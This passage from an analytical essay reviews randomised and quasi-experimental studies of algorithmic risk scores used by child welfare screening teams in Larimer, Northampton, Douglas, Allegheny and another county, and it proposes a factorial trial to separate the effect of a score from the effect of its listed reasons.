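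To reject a prediction, she would then give the fact behind her decision. When the outcome becomes known, the agency could work out how often each kind of rejection was right. If rejections based on an input error are usually right and those based on a general feeling are usually wrong, the agency would know which to encourage. This is hard in screening because when a team closes a report without investigating, the agency may never learn whether the child was safe.

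## What happens when experts use these tools at work?

In a trial in Larimer County, Colorado, a child welfare team could see a risk score for some families, chosen at random. Grimon and Mills matched child welfare records with hospital records from across the state to measure what happened to children after the team's decisions. Hospital records can reveal some of the harm that an agency misses when it closes a report. The screen gave no reasons for the score, so the trial tested a much plainer display than the list of contributions that the screeners in *Sibyl* preferred.

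### The Larimer County trial

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five workers met, drawn from a pool of about 170. A team read out the caller's account, and then one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the referral in the tool. The screen showed each child's score, from 1 to 20, for families in the intervention group and no score for families in the control group. The team then discussed the family until everyone agreed on a decision.

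Managers encouraged the teams to consult the score but did not require it. Teams wrote down a score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where one was available, and some may have looked at a score without recording it.

The workers knew which records the model used and that it did not use the current allegation. They could look up nearly all the same records themselves, so the score mostly summarized the family's history rather than giving them new facts.

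Each household stayed in its group for the whole trial, even if someone reported the family again. The children had 2.2 referrals each on average, so if the software had randomly assigned groups again at every referral, many control families would have received a score at some point.

### Fewer injuries, with a wide margin of error

Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, and combined them into a harm index:

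$$H_i = \frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{y_{ik}-\bar{y}_k}{s_k}\right)$$

Here $y_{ik}$ is child *i*'s number of visits of type *k*, and $\bar{y}_k$ and $s_k$ are the control group's average and standard deviation for that number. Dividing the average in brackets by *s*, its standard deviation in the control group, makes one unit of the index equal to one standard deviation. The index includes only visits from 30 days after the child entered the trial, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

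| Outcome | Control group average | Change when the score was available | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| High-priority visits per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury visits | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
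| Visits for assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

The 21 per cent fall in injuries amounts to one fewer hospital visit for about every 29 children. Based on the standard error, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent. An earlier version of the paper put the fall at 29 per cent. The February 2026 version leaves out 544 children from an overflow group whose workers did not use the tool. It also corrects a software error that had made a reduction in health disparities look highly significant.

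All six kinds of visit became less frequent, which is encouraging, but the categories overlap. A single emergency visit for an assault could count as high-priority, as an injury and as an intentional injury. The researchers chose the six outcomes in advance, but not the method for combining them. Most of the other methods they tried gave similar results, but a simple count of distinct visits gave a weaker one (p = 0.100).

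The clearest difference was among the children with the most hospital visits of these kinds. About 1.5 per cent of the control group were in the worst 1 per cent of the whole sample on the harm index, compared with about 0.6 per cent of the intervention group (p = 0.004), a difference of roughly 20 children. This is the outcome a child protection agency would most want to see, but Grimon and Mills had not planned the comparison, so it needs repeating elsewhere.

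### Why the score helped teams that did not follow it

Teams investigated about 30 per cent of children in both groups, and the rate hardly depended on the score in either group, so the result cannot be explained by teams investigating more of the children with high scores.

A team can have good reasons not to investigate a high-scoring child's case. The law may not allow an investigation if the current allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect, and the agency may already know the family well. Within the previous year, the agency had investigated 30 per cent of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added little.

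The teams seem instead to have become better at choosing among children with similar scores. The best evidence comes from the children they screened out. Nobody investigated these children after the referral, so any difference in their later hospital visits should reflect which children the teams chose to screen out. Their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, although the difference was only borderline significant.

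Investigators' findings support the same conclusion. They found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, and on 6 per cent when it did not. The investigators did not normally see the score, so a high score is unlikely to have made them look harder.

Suppose two children both score 19 because of several past referrals about a violent father. The first child's father has moved away, and the new report is about a missed school day. The second child's father has just come back. A team that decided by score would treat the two cases alike. Asking what has changed since the earlier referrals would lead the team to investigate the second case, and choosing it over the first would not change the average score of the children investigated.

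Grimon and Mills propose that the score worked by directing attention to information the model did not have. They looked for signs of this in the notes teams wrote during discussions. When the score was available, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039). A topic model, which sorts text by subject, could also distinguish notes written with the score available from those written without it slightly better than chance.

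This is fairly weak support. A team might write "prior" while guessing why the score was high, without discussing the family any more carefully. The screen also listed a separate score for each child, which could prompt someone to mention siblings. The notes vary a lot in detail and may not record what changed a team's mind.

The benefits were concentrated in the harder cases, which fits the proposed mechanism better. Access to the score lowered the harm index by about 0.1 standard deviations when the notes contained a sign of uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear", and made almost no difference in other cases. The same pattern appeared when discussions of 15 minutes or more were compared with shorter ones. A summary of the family's history would save the most effort in these harder cases, leaving the team more time for the new allegation. However, children in these cases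 also had more hospital visits to begin with, so there was more harm to prevent.

The trial partly rules out a simpler explanation, that checking the tool reminded teams to think about the family's history, because teams also opened the tool for control families. For 11 per cent of children in the intervention group, a temporary fault stopped workers from seeing the score when they tried, and those children fared about as well as the control group. There were only about 250 of them, too few to show much by themselves. Grimon and Mills accept that they cannot separate the effect of the information in a particular score, such as 17, from the effect of seeing any score at all.

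### Supervisors in Northampton County

A second randomised trial has since found different benefits. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested a risk score on 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors received the score alongside the standard case records and decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

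The children with the highest scores received more intervention in Northampton but not in Larimer. The two results are compatible because the Larimer trial had only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting a 15 per cent change in removals, so it could easily have missed an increase like the one in Northampton. The trial also found 5 per cent fewer new referrals, a difference that could be due to chance.

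The two trials also measured success differently. A later report of maltreatment depends on somebody noticing a problem and calling, and a child in foster care is no longer at home, where someone might notice and report the parents' behaviour. Some of the fall in reports in Northampton could therefore be a result of the extra placements. Hospital visits are a more independent measure, though they miss neglect that doesn't lead to a visit.

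LehighValleyNews.com's *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate* describes a public demonstration of the county's tool. The version shown may have differed from the one in the trial. The score appeared on a dial with five coloured sections, from light blue for very low risk to bright red for very high. The county's director of human services said that "very low" meant about a 1 per cent chance of entering out-of-home care within a year, and "very high" about 38 per cent.

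The staff who first reviewed a report did not see the score. If they decided against an investigation, their supervisor entered the case in the tool. When the score was between 1 and 8, the supervisor could close the case without reading the file.

In Larimer, the score seems to have made teams think harder about difficult cases, whereas in the Northampton demonstration a low score meant the supervisor did not have to think about the case at all. That frees time for other files, but it also removes the second reader who might have noticed a serious new allegation against a family with little history.

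### Why the Douglas County trial could not settle the question

Douglas County, Colorado, had started earlier, introducing its tool in February 2019 through a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The Centre's *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) explains that the developers left the evaluation to others. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman carried it out.

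According to Grimon and Mills, that trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but it lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children. One reason was disruption from the pandemic. Another was that the trial randomized which teams had access to the score on which days, so a family could be in the control group for one referral and the intervention group for the next.

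Suppose that each referral has a 50 per cent chance of going to a team with the score. After *n* referrals, the chance that at least one team has seen the family's score is

$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

If a trial randomises by team and day, with even odds of showing the score, a family has a 75 per cent chance of having had a score at least once after two referrals and an 87.5 per cent chance after three. A researcher studying whether the score prevents injuries over two years then has few families left that never had one. Randomising this way works better for outcomes in the meeting itself, such as the length of the discussion.

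Whether teams agree with a score is a poor measure of whether it helps them. Eiermann and colleagues analysed recordings of meetings in Douglas County, where teams mostly found reasons to discount a surprising score. The Larimer teams did not follow the score closely either, but children still seem to have benefited.

### A county where only morning teams saw the score

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. For technical reasons, the score was available in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. Each team had a supervisor and up to three caseworkers, with an hour for up to four referrals. Their screen showed a score from 1 to 20, a colour from green to red and a label from "very low" to "very high".

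A situation like this can sometimes replace a randomised trial. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the morning with the change in the afternoon:

$$\text{effect} = (M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}) - (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}})$$

where *M* and *A* are the shares of referrals that morning and afternoon teams screen in. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48 per cent and afternoon teams 37 per cent. If the morning rate had always been 11 points higher, the tool would have had no effect.

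Haim and Vaithianathan present their study as using this method, but they acknowledge that unreliable time stamps prevented them from separating morning and afternoon meetings before the tool arrived, so they had neither of the "before" figures. They adjusted for differences between supervisors and cases, but these adjustments cannot show how the morning teams would have behaved without the score.

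The paper concludes that the tool led teams to investigate fewer low-risk referrals and to choose a less intrusive assessment more often. Its most complete model supports only part of this. When teams used the tool, the screen-in rate for referrals labelled "low" was about 9 percentage points lower. For those labelled "very low", however, the rate of formal investigations was 6.2 points higher and the rate of informal assessments 8.0 points lower, which is the opposite of a shift to less intrusive assessment.

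The effects also seemed to fade, even though teams appeared to use the tool more over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers had either absorbed its lessons or learned to ignore it. The two explanations would call for opposite responses from a designer, but the study cannot show which is right. In Larimer, the benefit was similar for children who entered during the first three quarters of the trial but absent for those who entered in the last quarter, perhaps because they had little time to visit a hospital before the records ended.

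The main differences between the four studies are easier to see together.

| | Larimer | Northampton | Douglas | Western county |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Grimon and Mills | Baron and colleagues | Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Haim and Vaithianathan |
| Who used the score | Team | Supervisor | Team | Team led by a supervisor |
| Display | A score for each child, with a chart of removal rates | Coloured dial at a public demonstration | Dial with a chart of removal rates | Score, colour and risk label |
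| Who or what had access | Random households | Random selection of referrals | Random teams and days | Morning meetings |
| Main result | Fewer hospital visits linked to harm | More placements at high risk, fewer later reports | Slightly shorter discussions | Small, inconsistent changes in decisions |

These results are not a sound basis for ranking the displays, because the counties also differed in their laws, staff, families and measures of success. For example, Larimer's success with a bare score does not show that colours or labels are harmful.

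### Does a red label change decisions?

Haim and Vaithianathan also used a regression discontinuity design, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the display. The model's estimate rises smoothly, but the colour and label change suddenly at certain cut-offs. For example, a score of 14 was yellow and "medium", while a score of 15 was orange and "high". If teams investigated many more of the referrals just above a cut-off than just below it, the change in display would be the likely reason.

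Most of the cut-offs made no difference. When the label changed from "high" to "very high" and the colour from orange to red, teams investigated more referrals and chose the formal track more often. When the label changed from "very low" to "low", teams investigated fewer, which makes little sense as a response to a higher label.

The test covered four cut-offs and two kinds of decision, so one or two differences could easily arise by chance, and the strange result at the bottom of the scale suggests that this happened. The comparisons also used fairly wide bands of risk, some of which overlapped, because narrower bands contained too few cases. The red label may well influence teams, but this test only justifies studying that question properly.

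The method is worth copying because it needs no new trial. Any agency that uses colours or labels already has cut-offs and records of the decisions made on either side of them. An agency could make the test much stronger by moving a cut-off slightly for a random half of its families. Two children with the same score could then get different colours, so the comparison would no longer depend on how similar scores of 14 and 15 are.

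### What Allegheny County's experience adds

The first version of Allegheny County's child welfare tool predicted both whether a child would be removed from home and whether the child would be referred again. The county's Department of Human Services explains that later versions dropped the second prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. For example, a neighbour who keeps calling can produce many referrals about a safe child. A better interface could not have fixed this, because the score predicted referrals rather than abuse or neglect.

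Some Allegheny screeners felt pressure to follow the tool, but they still corrected faulty scores. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that the workers' decisions had smaller racial disparities than the tool would have produced on its own.

The tool may also have reduced racial disparities in the workers' own decisions. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) found smaller gaps between Black and White children in screening decisions and removals after the county introduced the tool. The study compared results over time without random assignment, and Vaithianathan leads the group that develops these tools. But Baron and colleagues, who had random assignment, found no evidence that a score widened racial disparities.

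The Larimer result is more dramatic but less certain. When teams did not see the score, they investigated Black children with below-average scores at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other children with similar scores, but the two rates were comparable when teams saw it. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, however, and some of the groups in this comparison may have contained as few as 23. The score could plausibly have narrowed the gap, since a low score gives a team a reason to question its first impression, but the estimated size of the gap is unreliable.

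Allegheny County attaches default decisions to some scores, and Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that other agencies consider something similar. Every referral labelled "high" or "very high" would go to an investigator unless the team gave a reason to override the default. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that the model predicts removals better than workers' decisions do. But the developers trained the model to predict removals, whereas the workers were deciding whether the current report justified a visit.

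Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened in Larimer if the score alone had determined which children were investigated. They ranked the children in the control group by score and imagined investigating the top 30 per cent.

- Where the team and the score agreed, they used the child's actual outcome.
- Where the team had investigated a child that the score would have left alone, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. This assumption favours the score.
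- Where the score would have investigated a child that the team had left alone, they subtracted a benefit from the child's harm index and tried a range of sizes for it.

Under realistic assumptions about that benefit, teams with the score did better than the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The claim in the paper's abstract that the combination would outperform automation is therefore too strong.

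The argument against a default is stronger for the children it would affect most, those with a score of 20 whom teams screened out. Their harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only about 0.1 above when they could (p = 0.070). A rule that sent all these children to an investigator might have helped teams without the score. But teams that could see the score were already picking out most of the children in danger, so the rule would mainly have added visits to families who did not need them.

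### A trial that could separate the score from its reasons

A trial that compares a tool with no tool usually tests the model's prediction together with the screen, the training, the managers' encouragement and the new habit of stopping to look something up. If children do better, any of these could be responsible.

The Larimer trial narrowed down the cause of the difference between its two groups of families more than most studies do. The same trained workers handled both groups and opened the same tool for both, so training and habit cannot explain the difference, which leaves the screen showing the scores. That screen combined several features, including a separate score for each child, extra emphasis on the highest score and a chart of removal rates. Nobody varied these features, so a designer cannot tell which of them to keep.

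The trial also does not show whether a list of reasons for the score would have helped. A list might have saved teams the search by showing them which part of the family's history to examine, or it might have explained a high score so readily that they stopped looking for what had changed. Both outcomes are plausible if the score works by directing attention, and the earlier experiments with explanations give little basis for choosing between them.

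Four versions of the screen would separate the effects.

| | No score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No factors | A: "No score available" | B: "17 out of 20" |
| Ten main factors | C: the factors alone | D: the score and the factors |

The software would assign each household to one version and keep it there. The effect of the score is the average of B − A and D − C, and the effect of the factors is the average of C − A and D − B. The difference (D − C) − (B − A) shows whether the two together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

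If B, C and D each lowered the harm index by 0.05 compared with A, the score and the factors would be interchangeable, probably because seeing either one leads a team to consider the family's history. If B lowered it by 0.05 and D had no effect, the list of factors would have cancelled the benefit of the score. Researchers who compared only D with A would have concluded that the whole tool was useless.

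Teams should record a provisional decision before they open the screen, so that researchers can see which version changes decisions and in which direction. The software should also log whether anyone opens the full list of factors. If nobody does, researchers would learn little about the reasons themselves from a finding of "no effect".

The main obstacle is the number of children a trial would need. Suppose that adding the factors changed the harm index by 0.025 standard deviations, half the effect of the score in Larimer. With data as variable as Larimer's, a trial would need about 37,000 children for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. At the Larimer trial's rate of enrolment, that would take 11 years. Counting the injuries that investigators find would reduce the number only to about 25,000. Detecting a combined effect would take four times as many children as detecting a separate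 effect of the same size.

One county could not run this trial alone, but several could run it together, since agencies in Colorado, Pennsylvania and California already use similar tools. They would have to agree on the same four screens and hospital measures. The extra software would be a small part of the cost. In Larimer, the tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that, and it could already show different screens to different households.
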